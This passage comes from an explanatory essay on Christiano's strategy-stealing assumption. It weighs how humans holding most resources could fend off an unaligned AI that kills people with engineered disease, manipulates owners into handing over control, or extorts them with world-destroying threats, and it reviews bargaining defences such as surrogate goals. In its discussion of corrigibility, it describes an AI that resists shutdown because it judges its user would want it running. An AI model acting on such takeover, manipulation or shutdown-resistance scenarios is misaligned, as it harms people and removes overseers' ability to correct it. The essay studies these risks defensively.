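Even an easier request, such as a plan that leaves humans in a good position next year, may depend on inaccessible facts. Christiano compared people who rely on what they can check to a company that makes every decision by testing which option scores better on some simple measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience and its research would stop. Rivals could also offer it deals with hidden drawbacks.

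Inaccessible facts may hamper aligned AI more than unaligned AI, even though both come from some kind of training. Christiano argues that an AI can learn to pursue a long-term goal that nobody chose. For example, an AI trained to maximize its reward over 50 minutes might go on to maximize it over 50 years. Any goal that benefits from gaining influence would make such an AI dangerous, whereas humans need their AI to pursue one particular goal. This asymmetry is a good reason to expect hard-to-check goals to be at a disadvantage, but its size depends on how models generalize. Christiano said he didn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

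He considered training a model to answer questions about inaccessible facts and checking that its answers were consistent. But the model might learn to give whatever answers its trainers would find convincing, like the human simulator in the vault example. He doubted that iterated amplification could overcome this on its own.

One reviewer was more pessimistic and thought that safety and performance probably trade off inherently. In that case, any method for extracting inaccessible information would either create a new vulnerability or reduce performance. The reviewer hoped instead that people would have aligned superhuman AI, and time to prepare defences, before anyone deployed a dangerous unaligned one. This would require a lead over unaligned AI, which competitive alignment is supposed to make unnecessary.

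### Deferring to users who make mistakes

Wei Dai's objection to corrigible AI, which he illustrated with chess, applies even without such hidden facts. People often misjudge what will serve them in the long run, and an AI that defers to their present wishes preserves those mistakes. It will therefore do much worse than an ideal planner, especially if unaligned AIs exploit the mistakes. Dai saw a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term success, and thought it explained many of the cases on Christiano's list.

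Christiano's reply relies on preferences-on-reflection, as in the chess example. Here the preferences are about near-term matters such as keeping control and gaining resources. Suppose a rival is quietly buying up a mineral that will soon be scarce. The user doesn't know this and has never asked for the mineral, but would want it after thinking the matter through, so the AI should buy some. Christiano added that a wish to stay in control makes little sense on any other reading, because users often can't tell whether they are in control.

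Wei Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, where an AI learned much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow learners were only components for one step of iterated amplification, and that an AI trained solely on narrow wishes probably wouldn't be both aligned and competitive. He also admitted that one of his older posts had used "narrow" to mean what he now called "short-term".

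To clear up the confusion, another commenter, Issa Rice, listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean. Christiano went through the list in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

| | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concerns the near future | Concerns the far future | He means short |
| 2 | The AI judges the next action | The AI optimizes the future for a fixed goal | He means short |
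| 3 | What the person wants now | What the person would want after much thought | "On reflection" means long |
| 4 | The AI searches for plans in a limited way | The AI's search finds surprising consequences | A separate matter of how good the AI is |
| 5 | The AI aims at "whatever the user wants" | The AI aims at the particular things the user wants | A separate distinction |
| 6 | The person can understand the reasons for an action | The person can evaluate them with help from AI | Not part of his definition |

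Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, was puzzled by the first answer, because someone who cared only about the near future would presumably want candy and junk food, even on reflection. Christiano explained that he judges near-future events partly by their later consequences, so for him the first two senses are much the same. A user with short-term wishes in this sense can still care about their health in thirty years.

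Christiano's answers largely rebut the charge that he was switching between two meanings. They also remove one obstacle to matching an unaligned AI. Wei Dai observed that an AI that took only actions its user could understand could never copy a superhuman strategy, but Christiano's definition does not limit the AI to such actions.

Rice still didn't see how the AI could satisfy both the user as they are and the user after reflection, since the point of reflection is that people change their minds. Christiano said "actual preferences" might be a better term, meaning whatever an AI would have to satisfy for him to prefer it to any other AI. He thought some idealized process of reflection was probably the best way to find out what these preferences are, but accepted that any particular process might fail, for example by making a person selfish.

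The disagreement matters most when a user tries to switch the AI off. A "corrigible" AI, in the original sense used by MIRI researchers, must at least tolerate this. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist. Christiano replied that being corrigible is not the same as satisfying the user's preferences-on-reflection, and that developers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard. This seems sensible, but Wei Dai's point still partly holds. An AI that always obeys the off switch will sometimes stop when its user would have been better off letting it continue, and an unaligned rival won't have that disadvantage. The disadvantage is probably small if users rarely use the switch.

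Without that safeguard, a lot depends on how well the AI predicts what its user would think on reflection. Wei Dai noted that the AI could correctly learn that a user wants it to be corrigible today, but model the user's reflection badly and conclude that they would change their mind. It could also misjudge the user's state of mind to begin with.

A commenter on Christiano's account of inaccessible information asked whether preferences-on-reflection might be inaccessible too. If they are, Christiano's reply to Wei Dai describes the kind of AI humans need but gives them no way to check whether they have it. Humans could count the money and computing power their AI had gathered, but they couldn't tell whether they would have wanted something else on reflection.

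## Accounting for vulnerable bodies and persuadable minds

Even if the humans in the 99-to-1 case get an AI that serves all their goals equally well, they can still die or change their minds. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano treats this as three separate problems. An unaligned AI could make the world unlivable for people (case 4 on his list). It could leave them alive but change what they want, so that their own loyal AI starts serving the unaligned AI's ends (case 5). Or some values could spread at the expense of others because people are more easily talked into them (case 6). These problems need different defences, since a sealed shelter can protect people from a virus but not from persuasion over the phone.

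### Bodies

In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the labour, the values are yours, and the children are what you value. Carlsmith expects biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but human values could still compete if AI does the work.

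People using a strategy-stealing approach still have to keep children safe while they compete with unaligned AI for influence. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible weakness of good values. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no such weakness during the contest, because it doesn't need to make any until it has won.

Suppose the unaligned AI releases an engineered pandemic that kills people but leaves computers unharmed. The humans' AI may be equally able to engineer a disease, but everyone who could catch it is on its own side. In Taylor's theorems, if two players swap actions, their results swap too. Here the action hurts humans whoever takes it, so they gain nothing by copying it. The same is true of ruining harvests or poisoning the air.

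Humans would need a different strategy that does as much damage to the AI, such as attacking its electricity, chips and data centres. In the 99-to-1 case, humans own nearly all of these and could refuse to supply the AI. As long as people do the mining, building and repairs, an AI that killed everyone would eventually lose its hardware, which is a strong deterrent until robots can do that work.

Humans would also have trouble counterattacking. A broad attack on the power grid would mostly hurt humans, whose own AI needs the same kinds of hardware. A narrow attack would require finding the unaligned AI's machines. And cutting an AI's power does less lasting harm than killing a person, because the AI can restart from a backup.

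### What AI can do in biology now

In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own, or had made or released a pathogen. Most available evidence is about whether AI helps people do laboratory work. That evidence matters for the pandemic case because an AI without capable robots would need people to do the physical work.

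*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

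This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Fewer participants succeeded than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with its clearest lead in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

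The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants were novices who may not have used the models well. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models were also from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. One recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. So bad advice held the novices back as well as their lack of hands-on skill, and newer models give less of it. The estimate of 1.4 is probably too low for current models, though only another trial could show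 by how much.

Developers publish their own assessments. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, the top of its scale. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organizations, on 30 October 2026 and rated it High for biology and chemistry. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but is allowed to answer more. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly.

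An unaligned AI wouldn't refuse questions for safety reasons, so its score would depend only on what it knows. OpenAI estimates this score by counting every refusal as correct, which gives GPT-Rosalind-6 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. This is an upper estimate, because the model would presumably have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. With this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations. OpenAI cautions that these tests measure specific abilities, not the full capacity to cause biological harm.

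Some newer tests come closer to measuring what an AI can do alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete by itself, using harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with the kind of raw data real laboratories produce, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short.

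AI can also design viruses. The Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses don't infect people.

An AI that wanted to start a pandemic today would probably still need people and laboratories. The unaligned AI in the 99-to-1 case could be much more capable, so current evidence is a better guide to how soon humans will need protection than to how much they will need.

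### What protection would cost

Aligned AI could help humans develop vaccines, detect outbreaks, filter air and store food. RAND, a policy research organization, recommends several layers of defence because no single safeguard is enough. Hindustan Times summarizes the layers as restricting access to dangerous tools, screening orders for precursor materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) adds that these defences should aim not to block legitimate research.

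Companies already do some of this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. But restricting access to models and screening orders for materials work best against people who depend on others to supply them, and would do less against an AI that ran its own laboratory.

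Governments and companies spend much less on such protection than on AI. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which also works on medicines and vaccines, will have £100 million from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Nobody knows what it would cost to protect everyone from a superhuman attacker, but we can calculate how much a given cost would matter.

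Suppose humans start with a share s of all resources and spend a fraction d of their own on defence that brings them no influence, while the AI spends nothing on defence. Humans' share of the remaining resources is then s(1 − d)/(s(1 − d) + 1 − s). The table gives illustrative results.

| Humans' starting share | After spending a quarter | After spending half | After spending three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
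| 99% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 87.1% | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| 60% | 52.9% | 42.9% | 27.3% |

Humans who start with 99% of all resources would still have more than the AI after almost any one-time expense. If they start with 60% and spend half on defence, they are left with 30% to the AI's 40%. To spend half and stay ahead, they need to start with more than two thirds. The gap is smaller if the AI also has to protect itself. If humans who start with 60% force it to spend a quarter of its resources this way, each side is left with 30%.

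A permanent slowdown in growth is more dangerous. If defence slows the humans' growth from 10% a year to 5%, as in the earlier example of the alignment tax, an AI that keeps growing at 10% overtakes humans who start with 60% of the resources in less than nine years. In the earlier example, this took 99 years. A small attacker can also require a large defence. An AI with 1% of the resources might use a fraction of that to develop a disease and force humans to devote half of their 99% to defending against it.

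These shares measure influence and don't reflect how many people survive. A few thousand people in well-stocked shelters could keep control of 99% of the world's resources while everyone else died. The strategy-stealing assumption would hold in that case, even though the result would be a catastrophe.

Christiano's extreme option is to store people and revive them later. Their AI would guard them, compete for resources, and wake them when it was safe. This should take far fewer resources than protecting billions of people who need to eat and breathe, but nobody yet knows how to revive a stored person. If everyone were in storage, nobody could correct the AI or switch it off, so people would have to be sure it was aligned before they went in. They would also give up whatever life they could have had in the meantime.

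### Changing what people want

A manipulator who changes what an AI's owner wants can gain control of the AI without tampering with it. For example, after many long conversations with a persuasive adviser, the owner of a large computing company might decide to give it to a foundation that is secretly a front for an unaligned AI. If the owner's AI simply does what the owner asks, it will help carry out the transfer.

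In the comments on his post, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this was worse than people opting out of the competition. If, for illustration, five of the 99 human groups opted out, the AI would have 1 of the 95 remaining units, or slightly more than 1%. If the five gave it their resources instead, it would have 6%.

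Humans can't easily manipulate the AI in return. A paperclip maximizer has already settled on its goal and has no reason to consider arguments against it. Someone might be able to retrain it, but it would try to prevent that. Humans are still undecided about their goals, so they have to stay open to new arguments, and a manipulator can exploit that openness.

Persuasion can favor one set of values even without an attack. Suppose two groups of equal size hold different values, and both have equally good AI to argue for them. Each year, the first group wins over 6% of the second, and the second wins over 4% of the first. The first group grows from 50% of the population to about 56.5% after ten years and eventually levels off at 60%. If its values also led its members to refuse to listen to the other side, it would eventually win over everyone.

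Some of these changes may be improvements. If people come to hold values they would have reached by thinking long and well, they haven't lost anything by their own standards. The danger comes from values that are persuasive for other reasons, such as being simple or flattering. Equal access to AI doesn't remove differences in persuasiveness, because better AI may make the more persuasive message spread faster. This can happen within a few years and among the same people, unlike the slow drift of values from one generation to the next.

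### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

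The human persuaders were skilled and had reasons to try hard, including a top prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament among 1,154 people and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

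| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. In this comparison, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching. Their own improvement of about a point was too small to distinguish from chance.

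The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The accuracy of the claims mattered little, and participants who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

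The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

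This fading is more reassuring about opinions than about control, because someone who signs away a company after a persuasive conversation can't get it back by changing their mind six months later. An attacker could also keep talking to its target, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

The study differs from the 99-to-1 case in other ways. Its participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the stakes were at most £1. People might defend their deepest values, or control of their fortune, much harder than their opinion on a policy. On the other hand, none of the AI systems was generally superhuman, and an unaligned AI could study its target for years. The experiments also didn't compare how easily AI could argue for and against the same position, so they don't test for asymmetric persuasion.

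### Isolation and its price

People could keep manipulators from reaching them by letting their own AI screen everything they read and hear, or by cutting themselves off entirely until the contest is over. They needn't lose much influence by doing this, because the human groups in Taylor's argument can compete separately without sharing secrets.

Protecting people from manipulation would also isolate them from each other. If an AI can manipulate one person into repeating its arguments, every friend and colleague becomes a possible channel of attack. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined that you change your mind about something and want to discuss it with Paul. Your AI warns you that if you do, Paul's AI will become more suspicious that someone has manipulated you, and may block you. Because the risk is greater for more unexpected ideas, people would learn to say only what everyone's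 AI expected them to say.

Even an accurate screening system would cause this problem if manipulation were rare. Suppose manipulation causes 100 of every 100,000 surprising changes of mind. A system that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 99 people who were manipulated and 4,995 who were not. About 98% of the people it blocks will have changed their minds on their own.

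Isolation may also prevent people from working out what they want. Most people need others to point out their mistakes and show them other ways to live. Someone who spent twenty years hearing only what a cautious AI let through would be safe from manipulation, but might end up with values they would have rejected after talking to a few friends.

### Using AI to defend human judgement

Less drastic defences would let people keep talking to each other. An aligned AI could shorten incoming messages, which would remove the advantage of volume that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But an AI like those in the study would still be as persuasive as a very good human persuader, who can move people by almost 10 points.

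It could also check claims as they arrive. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check the claims in their conversations, and their participants needed such help. Fact-checking would stop a persuader who relies on falsehoods, but not one who selects true facts that all support one side. To counter that kind of selection, people would need an AI that supplies the missing facts or argues the other side. Labelling messages as AI-generated looks less promising, since earlier research found that labels didn't make the messages less persuasive.

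A deeper defence is to have the AI serve people's preferences-on-reflection. If the company owner would, after thinking well, regret giving the company away, the AI should at least warn the owner, and perhaps refuse. This would make persuasion much less effective as an attack, because changing what someone says they want would no longer be enough.

But the AI may then have no reliable way to tell manipulation from an honest change of mind. A manipulator could also persuade the owner to switch the AI off. An AI that always complies is open to this attack, but if it refuses whenever it suspects manipulation, it is no longer fully corrigible. An AI that suspected manipulation every time its owner disagreed with it would be especially worrying.

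The AI that does the screening is also in the best position to manipulate its owner, because it decides what the owner hears and the owner can't easily check what it left out. People could reduce this risk by comparing what AI systems from different developers let through, although this helps only if the systems don't share the same flaw.

Delay may be the most practical protection. Since most of the effect in the study faded within months, people could require a long wait before any decision that gives away control of money, computing power or the AI itself. They could also require the agreement of others who hadn't spoken to the same adviser. Neither rule requires detecting manipulation or restricts ordinary conversation. A persistent manipulator could still wait, and some good opportunities would expire. But if the rules covered only the few irreversible decisions, humans with 99% of the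 resources could probably do without those opportunities.

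## Accounting for threats to destroy what everyone shares

An unaligned AI that can't persuade people to hand over their resources could still threaten to destroy those resources. Christiano calls this problem value-sensitive bargaining, because what each side can extract from the other depends on what it values. In his example in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless everyone agrees to an even split. The X-agents correspond to humans and the Y-agents to the unaligned AI. Destroying the world would also destroy everything the AI has, whereas an engineered disease could kill people and leave the AI unharmed.

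### Why humans can't copy the threat

Suppose the world is worth 100 units, of which humans hold 99 and the AI holds 1. Either side can build a machine that destroys everything unless the other side meets the builder's demand, and nobody can switch the machine off. The AI would risk 1 unit for a chance at 50, so the machine is worth building if the chance that humans give in is above 2%. Humans would risk 99 units to gain at most 1, so they would need to be more than 99% sure that the AI would give in. The AI would have little reason to, since a demand for its only unit would leave it with nothing either way.

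Dividing humans into 99 groups, each with 1 unit like the AI, doesn't restore the symmetry. Groups that share values also care about what the other 98 would do with their units, so the shared values that help a majority find partners also give it more to lose from a threat. A human group that cared only about its own unit could make the AI's threat just as well, but then humans would face two extortionists. Taylor's theorems don't help, because they assume the winnings always add up to the same total.

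### Whether to pay

If humans give in, they keep 50 units. If they refuse, they keep 99 units when the AI doesn't carry out its threat and nothing when it does. Refusing is therefore better on average if the chance that the AI holds back exceeds 50/99, or about 51%.

Smaller demands are harder to refuse.

| AI's share if humans pay | Humans' share | Refuse if the chance of destruction is below |
|---|---|---|
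| 50 | 50 | 49.5% |
| 25 | 75 | 24.2% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 98 | 1.0% |

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser writes that states making threats want the largest possible concession, but larger demands carry a greater risk of war. An AI making threats has to weigh this too, so a clever extortionist would probably ask for much less than half.

These figures assume that half the world is worth about half as much as all of it. If people thought 50 units were nine tenths as good as 99, they should pay unless they were at least 90% sure that the AI would hold back. But a second group could then demand half of what humans had left, and paying again would leave humans with 25 units.

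After a refusal, the AI must either keep its 1 unit or destroy it along with everything else. An ordinary blackmailer might carry out a threat so that the next victim believes it, but destroying everything leaves no further victims. An AI that cares only about its own share therefore has no reason to carry out the threat, unless it has already given up the choice by building the machine. Giving up the choice becomes less attractive as the AI has more to lose. An AI with 10 units would build the machine only if it thought the chance of payment was above 20%. This reasoning applies less well to an AI that places no value on its unit, a machine that malfunctions, or a threat to destroy one part of the world at a time.

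### How threats and commitments shape a bargain

John Nash, who devised the strategy-stealing proof for Hex, also developed a theory of bargaining. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended it to situations where threats play a role. His solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if talks failed.

If failed talks leave humans with 99 units and the AI with 1, neither side can gain from a bargain, so the split stays the same. If both get zero when talks fail, the solution maximizes h × (100 − h), where h is the humans' share. That gives each side 50, which is the split the Y-agents demand. If the AI threatens to destroy only half of what each side holds, humans get 74.5 units and the AI gets 25.5. Humans can't do better by threatening destruction as well, since both sides would still get zero if talks failed.

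The result depends on how many parties are bargaining. Suppose the 99 human groups negotiate separately and each cares about the total human share. The product is then h⁹⁹ × (100 − h), which is largest when h is 99, so the AI gets only its original unit. Ray and Vohra (2024) study a version of Nash's rule in which coalitions can also make threats. In their solution, these threats limit which bargains are possible but, unlike the results of failed talks, are not subtracted from the payoffs. Humans cannot use any of these formulas to determine whether the AI would carry out its threat, and the even split follows only if both sides believe that it would.

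An extortionist can make a threat believable by removing its own ability to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," and recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw this at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations. By binding itself, a party with 1% of the resources can become the stronger bargainer. Once the AI has built its machine, humans can only choose between 50 units and nothing.

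Humans can use the same tactic if they act first. If they bind themselves never to give in, and the AI knows this, it has nothing to gain from building the machine. But a 2% chance that they will give in is enough to make the machine worthwhile, so the tactic works only if the AI is at least 98% sure that they will refuse.

Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, which is dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out. In the 99-to-1 case, the AI could build its machine while humans were making their refusal irreversible, and the world would end even though both sides would have preferred almost any other outcome.

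The Center doubts that it would solve the problem for each side to commit only if the other hasn't made an incompatible commitment, because each may expect its rival to exploit that condition by making a high demand. Commitments that often fail to bind may do less damage than ones that always bind, such as a machine that nobody can switch off. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models players who try to commit before talks but may find themselves free to compromise later. As their power to commit shrinks toward zero, the outcomes approach a general form of Nash's solution, in which the two sides' gains can have unequal weight.

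### Refusing as a policy

The calculation changes if the AI knows that humans will refuse, because it may then never make the threat. If humans always give in, they should expect a demand and end up with 50 units. If they never give in, they lose the world only if the AI makes the threat and carries it out. If the chance of that is 5%, they keep about 94 units on average. Refusal is the better policy on these numbers, although a 5% chance of losing everything is still terrible.

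The policy of refusing to give in is hard to make believable, because people under threat tend to reconsider. Humans in the 99-to-1 case want corrigible AI, which they can overrule. That means they could also order it to give in, and the unaligned AI would account for this. The humans could instead deploy a separate agent with fixed instructions that the unaligned AI can inspect, but then they couldn't correct the agent if the instructions turned out to be wrong.

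The agent would also have to recognize a threat. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann notes that threats are difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. An AI that asks for more resources in return for useful work is trading, but one that offers to stop doing something dangerous might be trading or making a threat. Baumann also warns that threateners may punish those who commit to refusing, to discourage others from committing. He still thinks refusal may turn out to be valuable.

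### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's own proposal is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann coined the term in 2017.

In Baumann's example, Alice comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still give in, because she hates the sphere as much as she fears death. But if she refuses, the worst outcome is a useless piece of platinum.

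Suppose humans' AI gives in to half of all threats, and the unaligned AI always carries out its threat after a refusal. When the threat is to destroy the world, humans average 25 units. When the threat is aimed at a harmless substitute instead, they keep all 99 units after a refusal, so their average rises to 74.5. They still lose 49 units every time their AI gives in, and Baumann acknowledges that his method does not prevent this kind of loss.

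The threatener also has to lose about as much from the substitute as from the original threat. With a platinum sphere the loss is far too small, because the unaligned AI could make one and keep its unit, so extortion would become more attractive. Burning its own unit would be a better match. The AI could then expect 25 units from either kind of threat, and a small concession should be enough to make it prefer the harmless one.

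In practice, the size of this concession is uncertain. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that threateners may have private information about the resources each threat would require. To be sure that they choose the substitute, a target has to make it noticeably more attractive, which weakens the target's bargaining position. Making the substitute goal credible is also difficult, because observers learn what an agent values from what it does. An AI that never spends anything on preventing platinum spheres doesn't appear to care about them.

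The 99 human groups would also have to coordinate their substitutes, whereas in Taylor's argument they could act separately. A threat against one group's substitute affects only that group. An extortionist might therefore prefer to threaten the world, which would affect every group at once, unless all the groups had adopted the same substitute or closely related ones.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute threat that would cost the threatener the same amount to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as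 spreading the rumours would cost. The model was meant to give in to both threats equally often.

Simply instructing the model worked badly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses worked much better, as did dividing the task into three separate prompts. The first asked the model whether a scenario contained a substitute threat, the second asked it to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third asked it to respond to the rewritten version. The model that made the final decision therefore never saw that the real threat was harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues designed it this way partly because a model that knows nobody will get hurt may be less willing to give in.

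They also checked whether the models had started to care about burning money in general. In situations without threats, the three-step method changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the trained models. It also had little or no effect on scores on tests of general ability.

The experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed only two responses to a threat, giving in or not. They didn't test whether an extortionist would choose the harmless threat. An unaligned AI would choose it only if it believed that humans would let their AI surrender half the world to stop someone from burning a little money. If humans could overrule their AI, they would be strongly tempted to, and the unaligned AI would go back to threatening the world.

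The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It also warns that developers could rule them out by accident. If a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for this case, but a misaligned AI could exploit any exception to such a rule.

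### Agreements that both sides can verify

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that leaves every party better off however the conflict would otherwise have gone. Such arrangements are useful because the parties often disagree about how it would have gone, and neither will accept a compromise if each expects the other to back down.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each of two players can dare or swerve. The players agree to write down their choices and reveal them together, and they bind themselves to better outcomes than the usual ones.

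| Choices | Usual payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement replaces each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. For example, if both players dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the usual crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. If only one dares, the second player makes a move they would never normally choose, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The first player then pays the second 3 if the first dared, or 5 if the second did. The incentives are the same as before, apart from scale, so the players should make the same choices as they would without the agreement, and neither has to concede anything about who would have won.

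This kind of agreement can't help in the simplest model of the 99-to-1 threat. That model has three outcomes: no threat (99 and 1), payment (50 and 50) and destruction (0 and 0). The first two already divide up the whole world, so the agreement can't improve either for one side without hurting the other, and must leave both unchanged. The agreement can only rescale each side's payoffs, by multiplying them by one number and adding another. A rescaling that leaves two of the humans' payoffs unchanged also leaves the third unchanged, so destruction still gives them zero. A surrogate goal avoids this restriction by changing what the bargaining AI cares about.

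Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around such limits by using an outside party. The players always choose the outcome with the largest total and give the outsider whatever they would otherwise have wasted. The outsider pays in advance for the right to receive it, and the players share the money. But if humans and the unaligned AI own everything between them, there is no outsider to make the payment.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a different approach, in which AI systems base their decisions on each other's inner workings, perhaps through contracts that a blockchain carries out automatically. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a program of this kind that starts with its original demands. If these lead to conflict, it proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the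 same one. In the Center's example, one side demands 50%, and the other demands 80% and has a doomsday device. With these programs, the two sides still fight for control, but without using the device.

Under certain assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues' method leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully given in to the other side. In the 99-to-1 case, that would guarantee humans 50 units and the AI 1, even if neither backed down. This is far better than destruction, but humans would then do no worse by refusing than by giving in, and the AI would do no worse by demanding half than by making no demand. The AI might therefore always demand half and humans might always refuse, wasting up to 49 units. The Center recognizes this danger and expects parties to join only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, but it considers how to ensure this an open question.

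All of this also depends on the parties keeping their promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that people can verify after the event. That could be enough for a promise to pay, but if a party broke a promise not to destroy the world, nobody would be left to check.

### Denying small groups the means

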